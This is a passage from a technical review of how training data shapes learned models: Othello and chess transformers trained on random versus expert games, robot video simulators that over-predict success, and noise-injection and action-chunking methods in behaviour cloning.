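A full game has about 60 moves, so with 1% of moves replaced, roughly 45% of games include at least one replacement. The championship model failed in 34% of games, which suggests that one unexpected move usually led it to make an illegal move later. Without replacements, it made no illegal moves in this test.

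However, the random-game model trained on nearly 180 times as many games, so the detour results could reflect the amount of data rather than its variety.

### Equal numbers of Othello games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of the same two datasets. The table shows how often the top-ranked move was illegal for versions not previously trained on ordinary language.

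| Model | 20,000 championship | 20,000 random | All championship | 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.7% | 26.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| BART | 16.6% | 31.7% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| T5 | 15.2% | 28.7% | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| Flan-T5 | 4.8% | 23.7% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 16.5% | 35.4% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Mistral | 14.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 37.8% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

With 20,000 games of each kind, every championship-game model made fewer errors than its random-game counterpart. Models trained on the full championship set, about 112,000 games after the researchers set some aside, also made fewer errors than those trained on 2 million random games. Models first trained on ordinary language showed the same pattern. The random-game models made fewer errors only when trained on the full set of more than 20 million games, which brought all their error rates below 0.1%.

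The same happened when a model had to produce two moves at once. With 20,000 games, GPT-2's error rate was 34.7% when trained on championship data and 70.8% when trained on random data. With the full datasets, the rates were 28.1% and 5.2%.

So the gap between 5.17% and 0.01% in the original experiment doesn't show that random games are better for learning to make legal moves than the same number of championship games. But the equal-size comparison has its own bias, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on held-out games from its own dataset. Championship players repeat popular openings and reach a much narrower range of positions than random play does, so the held-out positions are probably more familiar to a model trained on 20,000 championship games than to one trained on 20,000 random games. The championship models may have learned that narrower range well without learning the rules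 any better. Testing both kinds of model on the same positions, or with the same detours, would help separate these explanations.

### Learning chess rules from human games and best moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had done poorly because its dataset was too small. Billions of human chess games are available, so Karvonen trained a 16-layer model on 16 million of them from the website Lichess. The model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

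Karvonen also edited the model's representation of the board to remove a piece that the model was about to move, leaving the transcript unchanged. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, often because the model moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal, so the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

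A large set of human games can therefore teach a model to track the board without any random play. However, the players' average rating was 1,690 on the Elo scale of playing strength, well below master level, so these were not expert games and the data include plenty of bad moves.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) provide a cleaner test of narrow actions in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter model on about 526 million positions, each labelled with the single move that the chess program Stockfish rated best, so the training data contained no examples of bad moves. For testing, they held out positions that players can reach only by promoting pawns, such as those with three white queens.

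| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of position | 100% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

In the unfamiliar puzzles, the model's only illegal moves came from moving a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield its king. It made 4 such errors in 342 positions that contained a pinned piece. As training went on, the model also came to rank legal moves above illegal ones, although it had learned only from the best move in each position.

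The task was easier because the model received the complete board as input and didn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. It also trained on positions from 10 million human games, which Stockfish would not have reached by playing only its own best moves. The data therefore covered a broad range of situations, even though the actions were extremely narrow. The model's legal moves weren't always good ones. On the boards with many knights, its choice matched Stockfish's only 2% of the time.

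### Testing whether a chess model is sound

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, returned to models that see only transcripts. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal continuations after a legal sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the model's choice. They call a model sound if

$$m(s)\in W(s)\quad\text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s)\neq\varnothing.$$

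One counterexample shows that a model is unsound. Soundness doesn't require a model to give every legal move a noticeable probability, so a model that perfectly imitates a cautious expert could pass. Soundness is therefore a fairer test of expert data than distinction recall.

To look for counterexamples, the researchers had each model play black from 1,000 openings of ten moves taken from its own training data. The white player made only legal moves and tried to lead the model into an error. Declaring the game over too early also counted as an error. The table shows results against an opponent that moved at random. All five models had 86 million parameters and were trained with ordinary next-token prediction.

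| Training games | Games with any error | Games with an illegal move | Average length in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 79.0 |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 82.3% | 72.4% | 65.4 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 106.5 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 14.9% | 12.1% | 51.8 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7% | 4.9% | 50.4 |

In the first column of results, the model trained on 16 million human games made an error in 10.7% of its games, compared with 67.3% for the model trained on 10 million random games.

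Counting only illegal moves, the rates fall to 9.3% for the random-data model and 4.9% for the human-data model, but the random-data model's games lasted twice as long, which gave it more chances to make one. Dividing by average game length, the random-data model made slightly fewer illegal moves, about 0.9 per 1,000 moves compared with 1.0 for the human-data model. With 500,000 games each, the figures are about 8 for random data and 11 for human data.

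This breakdown should be read with caution because the separate rates don't add up to the totals. For the model trained on 10 million random games, illegal moves account for 9.3% of games and false endings for 16.4%, which leaves most of the 67.3% total unexplained. Very long games may account for some of the rest, since the training data stopped at 150 moves and many of the models failed suddenly beyond that point.

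A stronger opponent searched for the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. The model trained on 10 million random games made errors in 97.2% of games against this opponent, and the model trained on Lichess games made errors in 38% to 39%. None of the 24 models in the study was sound.

### Training directly on legality

Balogh and Jelasity also trained versions of their models on all the legal moves in each position instead of only the move played. This gives the models the information they otherwise lack to tell illegal moves from bad ones. The table compares how often the two versions made illegal moves in held-out games of the same type as their training data.

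| Training games | Trained on the move played | Trained on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 high-quality human | 3.60% | 3.29% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 0.23% | 0.09% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 500,000 random | 3.66% | 4.61% |
| 2 million random | 0.86% | 1.38% |
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 0.15% |

The direct signal helped with all three sets of purposeful games and with none of the random ones. We would expect this if purposeful games contain too little information about which unplayed moves are legal, while random games already contain enough.

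The improvement didn't extend to games against the random opponent, where the Lichess version trained on all legal moves made an error in 91.4% of games. Its training did not favor winning moves, so its games averaged 131.7 moves and often approached the length at which the models broke down.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a different remedy, using reinforcement learning to reward a chess model for legal moves. The model still chooses among those moves based on patterns it learned from grandmasters' games, so it can learn the rules better without losing its style.

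### Starting from unfamiliar positions

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model looked sounder than it was. They argued that because it gives most of its probability to a few good moves, it tends to bring the game back towards familiar positions. To test this, they replaced its openings with random legal moves that did not appear in its training data. The random opponent then took over as before.

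| Opening | Games with any error |
|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% |

The error rate rose almost fivefold with the same model and the same opponent, so dataset size can't explain the change. This is good evidence that the model's reliability depended on familiar positions, but weaker evidence that the model steers back towards them, which the researchers didn't measure directly.

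Even 49.5% is lower than the random-data model's 67.3%, but the two figures come from different conditions. The random-data model started only from openings in its own training data, not from the unfamiliar ones. A fair test of it would include positions from strong human play, which random players rarely reach.

A model may also play worse in a strange position because it is imitating a weak player. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the 16-layer chess model's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the model may have been predicting the bad moves such players would make. Adding a direction associated with high skill to its activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, so the model still had at least part of its ability. Karvonen measured wins in this experiment,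 not illegal moves, so the same explanation may not apply to the errors that Balogh and Jelasity found.

For models trained on 500,000 games, the probes correctly identified 74.7% of pieces with human data and 60.1% with random data. For the largest datasets, the figures were 91.8% and 88.1%. These results give little support to the idea that human games leave a model with a worse record of the board. However, each model was again tested on held-out games of the kind it was trained on, and the random-data scores may be lower partly because the scattered pieces of a random game are harder to track.

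Balogh and Jelasity doubt that their models rely much on the information these probes read. An opponent that chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible caused fewer errors than a random opponent did in most of the next-token models. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits, but Karvonen edited earlier layers, and these probes read only the last one.

### Which claims hold in both games

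In both games, models trained on purposeful play became much less reliable when unusual moves led to unfamiliar positions. The chess result is more convincing because it compares one model with itself, whereas the Othello model that handled unusual moves well also had far more training data.

Random play is not generally better than expert play for learning the rules. In Othello, it is no better when the datasets are the same size and each model is tested on games like those it was trained on. In chess, the result depends on which errors are counted. Random data look much worse when false endings are included, but about the same or slightly better when the measure is only illegal moves per move played. In both games, more data of either kind helped.

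Narrow choices also limited learning less than the example of the fork in the path would suggest. Chess pieces move by the same rules in every position, so a model can learn from a good queen move in one game that a terrible one is legal in another. The model trained only on Stockfish's best moves could do this across hundreds of millions of varied positions. The results don't show how well it would have done if Stockfish had also chosen the positions.

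## Learned simulators trained mostly on successes

The taxi and board-game models learned about their environments only as a by-product of predicting moves. Learned simulators instead train directly on the results of actions. For robots, such a simulator is usually a video generator that takes recent camera images and a short series of commands and predicts the next images. If nearly all its training recordings end in success, it can still be badly wrong about failure.

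### Running a policy inside a video model

In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of a da Vinci surgical robot. They further trained Cosmos, a general-purpose video model from NVIDIA, on endoscope video paired with the movements of the robot's arms.

Video models of this kind typically learn by removing noise. Training corrupts the true future video with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network estimates that noise from the corrupted video $z_t$, the noise level $t$, the earlier images $x$ and the commands $a$:

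$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,x,a)\rVert^2.$$

This loss penalises wrong predictions only for the commands in the recordings. If no recording contains a missed grasp, the loss does not penalise a simulator for predicting that missed grasps end in successful lifts.

A test of a policy then runs as a loop:

1. The policy receives a real starting image and chooses its next actions.
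2. The simulator takes 12 of these actions and generates the next 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds of video.
3. The policy receives the last generated frame and chooses again.
4. When the attempt ends, a person or a trained classifier judges whether the video shows a success.

The share of simulated attempts that succeed estimates how often the policy would succeed on the real robot, without anyone having to reset the robot by hand after every attempt. The same loop can also improve the policy, which makes several attempts in the simulator while reinforcement learning makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. A simulator that turns failures into successes would overestimate the policy's success rate and reinforce its mistakes during training.

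### How the scene can outweigh the action

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term optimism bias for the tendency to predict success when the commands should lead to failure. They suggest that a simulator trained on successes combines a strong expectation from the scene with a weak correction for the action:

$$p(v\mid x,a)\propto p_{\text{prior}}(v\mid x)\;p_{\text{residual}}(v\mid x,a),$$

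where $v$ is the predicted video.

Suppose a gripper is above a cup, and 99 out of 100 such scenes in the training data end with the cup in the air. The command closes the gripper only halfway, which can't lift the cup. If the network's correction for this command favours failure by ten to one, the combined odds are still 9.9 to 1 in favour of a lift, a probability of about 91%. Lowering that to 9% would take a correction of a thousand to one. Training on successful recordings does little to teach the network such a strong correction.

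The formula is a hypothesis about what the networks learn, but their behaviour fits it. Yang and colleagues altered successful commands in six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and an overshoot on the approach. They found optimism bias across the 12 model configurations. Larger models didn't reliably follow commands better, and realistic-looking video was a poor indicator of whether a model followed them.

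### Six hours of demonstrations or six hours of play

Existing simulators differ in many ways besides their data. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by training the same video model on six hours of either human demonstrations, human play or robot play. For the robot play, a vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, often in unusual wording, and a robot policy attempted them with varying results.

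The table shows LPIPS, a measure of how different the predicted and real images look. Lower is better.

| What happens in the test clip | Demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

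The three models perform almost equally on successes, but on missed grasps the model trained on robot play has about 18% less error than the one trained on demonstrations. The amount of data can't explain this difference because each model was trained on the same number of hours. The advantage of human play is less consistent. On SSIM, another measure of image similarity, the model trained on human play did slightly worse on missed grasps than the one trained on demonstrations. Both measures compare whole images, so they don't show how often a model put the object in the wrong place.

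Robot play is far from random movement. The policy already knew how to handle objects, and the instructions kept it near them.

### Inflated scores for robot policies

Zbinden and colleagues measured how much leaving failures out of a simulator's training data distorts policy test results. Their first simulators, trained only on successes, often showed success where the real robot would have failed. In one typical error, a needle snapped into a gripper that wasn't lined up with it. They then recorded failed attempts and trained one version of the simulator with them and one without.

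They tested three policies, each half trained and fully trained, on picking up a needle, handing it over, passing it through a practice pad and tying a knot. With $S_i$ as the success rate in the simulator and $R_i$ as the rate on the real robot, the mean bias error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i).$$

The bias was 0.325 for the simulator trained without failure episodes and 0.140 for the one trained with them. With biases of that size, a policy that really succeeds 40% of the time would score about 72% in the first simulator and 54% in the second.

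Adding failures to the training data hardly changed the ranking of policies. The ranking error, where zero is perfect, was 0.146 without failures and 0.129 with them. For knot tying, the success-only simulator's scores even correlated better with the real success rates (0.92 compared with 0.84). A success-only simulator might therefore help a laboratory choose between two policies, but not decide whether either is good enough to use. However, the failure episodes were additional recordings, so the better simulator, which was trained with them, also had more data.

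*ProWorld*, a more general robot simulator, shows the same pattern. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) added failures by replaying successful movements in a physics engine with the arm shifted so that it missed the object. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. But according to their fitted lines, a policy that never succeeds in reality would score about 18% in simulation without the added failures and 11% with them. At a real success rate of 90%, the scores would be 87% and 84%. Correlation barely reflects this change because it ignores any constant offset.

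### Measuring optimism and discrimination

A simulator can also become less optimistic by predicting failure more often, without learning anything about actions. Xu and colleagues therefore measured optimism and discrimination separately. Their main tests used Cosmos Policy, a released model that chooses actions, predicts future images and gives each action sequence a value that is higher when it predicts success. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of benchmarks for a simulated robot arm.

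They used four measures:

- Value optimism is the share of failing action sequences with a value above 0.5.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or below.
- The value gap is the average difference between the value $V$ of a successful sequence $a^+$ and that of a failing sequence $a^-$ from the same context: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i[V(x_i,a_i^+)-V(x_i,a_i^-)]$.
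- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model that gives every sequence a value of 0.1 has no optimism, but its false-alarm rate is 100%, its value gap is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

### Changing a success partway through

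Xu and colleagues' repair method, CureWM, creates failures from successful demonstrations. For a recording of the arm picking up a bowl, for example, CureWM keeps the commands unchanged until the grasp, then weakens the grip by a chosen amount and replays the whole sequence from the same starting state. It repeats this at several severities, using the six kinds of change from *MiraBench*. Some altered sequences still succeed, so the researchers label each one only after running it.

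They then train the released model further on its original data plus the replays, without changing its architecture or training objective. Failed replays have a target value of zero. For a success, the target is the final reward, discounted by 1% for each remaining step.

For the LIBERO-Goal tasks, 27 demonstrations produced 242 failed and 580 successful replays. The official data already contained 300 failures among 2,000 recordings, so the original model had been trained on failures but still couldn't distinguish them from successes.

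The table compares CureWM with a baseline that had the same amount of further training on the official data alone. Each cell shows the baseline first and CureWM second. The training replays came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three rows test transfer.

| Tasks | Value optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
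| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The LIBERO-Goal test contained 484 failures and 1,196 successes. CureWM correctly gave low values to about 239 more failures than the baseline, but it also wrongly gave low values to about 84 more successes. These results come from the best of four training runs. Across all four, optimism ranged from 30.2% to 43.0% and averaged 37.9%.

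On LIBERO-10, the model gives almost every sequence a low value, including the successes, so its low optimism of 2.51% is not evidence that it recognizes failures. The discount may be part of the reason for the low values. It halves the target after 69 steps, so even a certain success has a target below 0.5 if it is more than 69 steps away. CureWM barely improved discrimination on these tasks.

The improvement was also uneven within LIBERO-Goal. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed at about 0.5 for unsteady contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms nearly doubled to 68.4%.

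The model improved more at scoring failing actions than at predicting images of their outcomes. On 231 of the failures, value optimism fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share of predicted images that looked more like the success than the failure fell from 55.8% to 45.0%.

Better predictions did not make the robot more successful either. Average task success on LIBERO was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.55% for CureWM. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one version trained on grasping replays opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the released model. Cosmos Policy also learns to copy the actions in its training data, including the failed replays. When the researchers stopped it from copying failed actions, it opened the drawer 20 times.

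### Which failures teach the most

Xu and colleagues also compared two sources of failures. They ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 new failures, and selected 140 of them. They took another 140 from the altered replays, with the same number for each task. Both training sets included the same official data and the same 580 successful replays, and training lasted the same length of time for each.

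| Added failures | Value optimism | Mean value of failures | Mean value of successes | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered the values of successes and failures by similar amounts. The counterfactual failures mostly lowered the values of failures.

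The likely reason is that a counterfactual failure has the same history as a success until the commands change, so the network has to use the action to predict both outcomes. A fresh failure may differ from every recorded success in starting position, path and timing, so the network can reduce its loss by learning that certain situations tend to go badly. This lowers the value of good actions in those situations too. Of the 140 fresh failures, 69 had a matching success from the same task and starting state, but the actions differed from the first step onward.

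The test favoured the counterfactual failures, though. All the test failures came from the same six kinds of change, and the 580 successful replays given to both models were natural counterparts only to the counterfactual failures. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The experiment shows that a model trained on counterfactual failures learns to recognise other failures of that kind, but it doesn't show that this training would work better for the mistakes real policies make.

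Another comparison shows why optimism alone is a misleading target. When the researchers labelled every altered replay as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the failures used in training fell to 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%. But the model had mostly learned to give lower values to successes and failures alike. The average value of successful actions dropped to 0.147, and the value gap on new tests was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

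### Tests with a real cup

For a physical robot arm, Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World, a simulator that predicts video but no value. They compared its final predicted image $\hat z$ with real images of the successful outcome $y^+$ and the failed outcome $y^-$:

$$s(a)=d(\hat z,y^-)-d(\hat z,y^+),$$

where $d$ is the distance between compressed versions of the images. If $s$ is positive for a failing action, the prediction looks more like the success.

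A simulator trained only on successful demonstrations of picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences. With CureWM, the number fell to 10. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, but CureWM trained on 145 recordings and the baseline on 31. Adding only CureWM's 24 successful replays to the baseline's training data didn't help. In the first half of the test, all 15 of that version's predictions for failing actions still looked like successes.

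Three people who hadn't worked on the project then judged some of the generated videos without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, 8 of 15 failing sequences appeared to succeed in videos from the unrepaired simulator, and none did with CureWM. The distance measure had given counts of 13 and 6, so it exaggerates the simulators' optimism, but it also showed a drop with CureWM. Repairing the simulator with cup replays didn't help when the robot had to pick up a cube instead.

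### Failing for the wrong reason

To fix a policy, an engineer needs to know how it will fail, not just that it will. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared how policies fail in seven learned simulators with how they fail in a reference environment. The main tests used RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and covered five policies and 20 tasks. Repeating the tests in RoboTwin itself showed how much the results vary by chance.

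The learned simulators' rates of planning and execution errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6.1 points between two runs of RoboTwin. The simulators were even worse at showing where in a task each policy fails, with correlations to RoboTwin of −0.12 to 0.10, while repeated RoboTwin runs reached 0.90. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. In the learned simulator DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

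The benchmark also includes 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rates differ sharply. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two learned simulators predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Across the 60 pairs, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change.

A simulator that always predicted failure would also understate changes, so understating a change isn't the same as optimism. The benchmark also doesn't vary the training data, so it can't show that a shortage of failures caused these errors.

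### Realistic failures after training on successes

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the others. Its simulator, Prophet, is built on the same version of Cosmos as the surgical one and was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a dataset of real robot recordings. It still generated believable failures in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching an object.

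The Prophet paper shows these failures as examples and doesn't report how often Prophet predicts failure when the real robot would fail. Its reinforcement learning results are indirect evidence that the predictions were useful. After three policies were trained inside Prophet, their success rates in a conventional simulator rose from 23.3% to 41.0%, from 38.9% to 51.0% and from 25.0% to 30.9%. The training method scores each attempt relative to others in its group, so a policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Prophet must therefore have produced enough informative failures, or near-failures, for the policies to learn from.

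Prophet's earlier training is one possible explanation. Before it was fine-tuned on BRIDGE, Prophet trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many kinds of robot, including two collections of play data. It may have learned from these what happens when a gripper misses, and kept that knowledge through fine-tuning. The surgical simulator started from the same Cosmos model but did not go through this stage, and the version trained only on successes was strongly biased.

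The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. They compared versions of the model with and without the earlier training, but they measured how closely motion in the generated video matched real motion, not how well the model predicted failures. On their own robot's data, the earlier training reduced the average motion error from 0.52 to 0.45. On LIBERO the benefit was small, and results got slightly worse on one of the four groups of tasks. The LIBERO version had also trained on a policy's own attempts, so its failures aren't evidence about the effects of success-only data.

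Broad earlier training isn't always enough either. For the cup task, Xu and colleagues used a version of Ctrl-World that had trained on DROID, a large robot dataset also included in Prophet's training data. After further training on successful cup demonstrations, the model still gave success-like predictions for 65 of 71 failures.

The type of failure may matter as much as the earlier training. In every successful recording, there are moments when the gripper is near an object but not touching it, and the object stays still. A simulator can therefore learn from successes alone that an arm that stops short of an object doesn't move it. The same recordings don't show what happens to a cup when the grip is too weak. The results for Xu and colleagues' baseline fit this explanation, with an AUROC of 0.88 for overshooting the approach but only 0.45 for a weak grip. Prophet's published BRIDGE failures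 may therefore be of the kind that a simulator can learn from successful demonstrations.

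## Adding noise, corrections and mistakes to the data

CureWM's altered replays require a simulator that can return to a recorded starting point and run the task again. Other methods add variety to the data during collection, or edit the recordings afterwards without running anything on the robot. Some methods include an expert recovering from a push, some include a beginner's errors, and some keep the failed attempts that people usually delete.

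### Pushing the expert off course

If a motor turns the steering wheel slightly at random while a careful driver is driving, the car drifts and the driver steers back. The recording then contains the examples of recovery that Pomerleau had to construct from shifted images.

DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, uses noise that resembles the learner's own errors. As Wang and Kantor (2026) explain in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, it compares the learner's action with the expert's in each state and computes the covariance of the differences:

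$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi_\theta(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

If the learner steers badly but controls its speed well, DART puts most of the noise into the steering. It then scales the noise to match a guess at the final policy's total error, records the expert acting under that noise, and updates the estimate. According to Belkhale and colleagues, DART can bring benefits similar to those of DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached.

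Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that a simpler version is enough. It uses random noise of a fixed size and collects the data only once:

1. Record some ordinary expert runs.
2. In the other runs, let the expert choose $u_t=\pi^*(x_t)$ but carry out $u_t+\sigma z_t$, where $z_t$ is a random vector no longer than 1.
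3. Save the expert's intended action $u_t$, without the noise.
4. Clone the expert from both sets of runs together.

Let $J_{\text{demo}}$ be the learner's squared error on this mixture, half of it noisy, and let $J_{\text{traj}}$ be the squared gap between the learner's and the expert's trajectories, added up over $T$ steps. Then

$$J_{\text{traj}}\le \frac{C\,T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{demo}},$$

where $C$ depends on the system but not on $T$. The system and the policies must be smooth, the expert must be able to stabilise the system, and the noise must not be too large. The bound grows linearly with the length of the task, not exponentially as in Simchowitz and colleagues' worst case for expert data alone. In their two-number example, where ordinary recordings hide the right correction, a single push that moves $x_1$ away from zero would reveal it.

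The noise enters the system through the controls, as a learner's errors do, so it moves the system furthest in the directions where those errors grow fastest. The learner can be less accurate in the other directions, so the noise doesn't have to satisfy persistent excitation, which requires the states to spread in every direction.

### Varied situations, consistent actions

If the recording saved the twisted steering angle instead of the intended one, the learner would copy the twists. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, with noise that shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Cloning the noisy actions worked very badly, but cloning the intended ones improved performance. Cloning the intended actions from one round of noisy collection did about as well as DAgger and DART, which need several rounds.

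Clean runs, recorded without added noise, are also useful. On a bend, random pushes can shift the car's average path, so a learner that sees only noisy runs may never learn the expert's exact path. Zhang and colleagues prove that noisy runs can leave such an error and that a single clean run would remove it. In their experiments, though, the proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

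Belkhale and colleagues had already separated two effects of noise. System noise moves the robot after the expert has chosen an action, so the recorded actions stay consistent. Policy noise changes the action itself, and the learner has to copy the changed action. They cloned scripted experts on two tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg, and compared the two kinds of noise at levels that produced the same spread of states.

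System noise generally improved the cloned policies, but too much of it hurt performance on the nut task. Policies trained with policy noise did moderately worse with large datasets and much worse with small ones, because random errors in the actions average out over hundreds of examples of similar states but not over two or three. The same variety of situations can therefore help or harm a policy, depending on whether the expert responds consistently.

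Even system noise can spread a fixed amount of data too thinly. Suppose a learner copies the expert perfectly in familiar states, and each transition has Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. The chance that its next state lies within $\epsilon$ of one of $N$ recorded next states, in every dimension, is

$$1-\Big(1-\operatorname{erf}\big(\tfrac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\big)^{d}\Big)^{N}.$$

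In two dimensions, with 200 examples and $\epsilon=0.1\sigma$, this is about 47%. Doubling the noise cuts it to 15%, and getting back to 47% takes about 800 examples. In ten dimensions, offsetting the same doubling would take roughly a thousand times as many examples.

Human demonstrations are harder to analyse. On the nut task, cloning 200 demonstrations from proficient operators succeeded 58% of the time, while cloning sets of 100 from operators graded "better", "okay" and "worse" succeeded 36%, 12% and 2% of the time. Neither the variety of states nor the measured inconsistency of the actions predicted these results, and the inconsistency was slightly lower in the "worse" set than in the proficient one. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their single-step measure missed differences in strategy, such as gripping different parts of the nut.

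### Carrying out several actions before looking again

Action chunking changes the learner rather than the data. The policy observes the state once, then carries out several actions before observing again. If the system settles by itself, a small error fades during the chunk, because the policy can't react to it and make it worse. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the task is. The chunk must exceed a minimum length, which is usually short. The policy must also be one that would be stable in some simulated system, which doesn't have to match the real one.

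On a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action didn't bring the same benefit. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which is unstable without constant feedback, so a system like that needs noisy demonstrations instead.

### Adding the noise after the recording

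DART's expert has to work with controls that keep twitching, and someone has to guess the right amount of noise. Wang and Kantor avoid both problems by adding noise to finished recordings. They first train a policy on 500 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching through clutter. An expert then takes over whenever the arm is about to hit something or has stalled. (In the experiments, a path-planning program played the expert.) For each of these interventions, the method:

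1. compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's, to find the directions in which the policy tends to err;
2. simulates runs guided partly by the recording and partly by the policy, and extrapolates from them to estimate how far the policy would stray alone;
3. shifts the recorded arm positions by random amounts of that size and shape, and computes a smooth path from each one back to the expert's trajectory;
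4. trains the policy on the original demonstrations, the interventions and the altered copies.

In a two-dimensional simulation of a three-jointed arm, plain cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. With interventions added, success rose from 79.9% to 87.3% over five rounds, and with the altered copies added as well, it rose from 82.0% to 89.3%. Noise of the best fixed size worked equally well, so the main benefit of calibrating the noise is avoiding the search for that size. That search would have to be repeated, because the best size shrank as the policy improved.

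In a photorealistic simulation of an engine room, the altered copies raised the success rate from 57.4% to 68.8% in the first round and from 58.1% to 63.4% in the second. These figures have standard errors of about four to six points, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

A simple controller computes how the arm can return to its path in each altered copy. Training on these copies can therefore teach the arm to make that correction, but the copies contain no new evidence about its surroundings.

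### Novices corrected by experts

Random pushes produce small, scattered mistakes, but a beginner may make the same large mistake every time. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) studied what a model can learn from examples of an expert correcting such a beginner.

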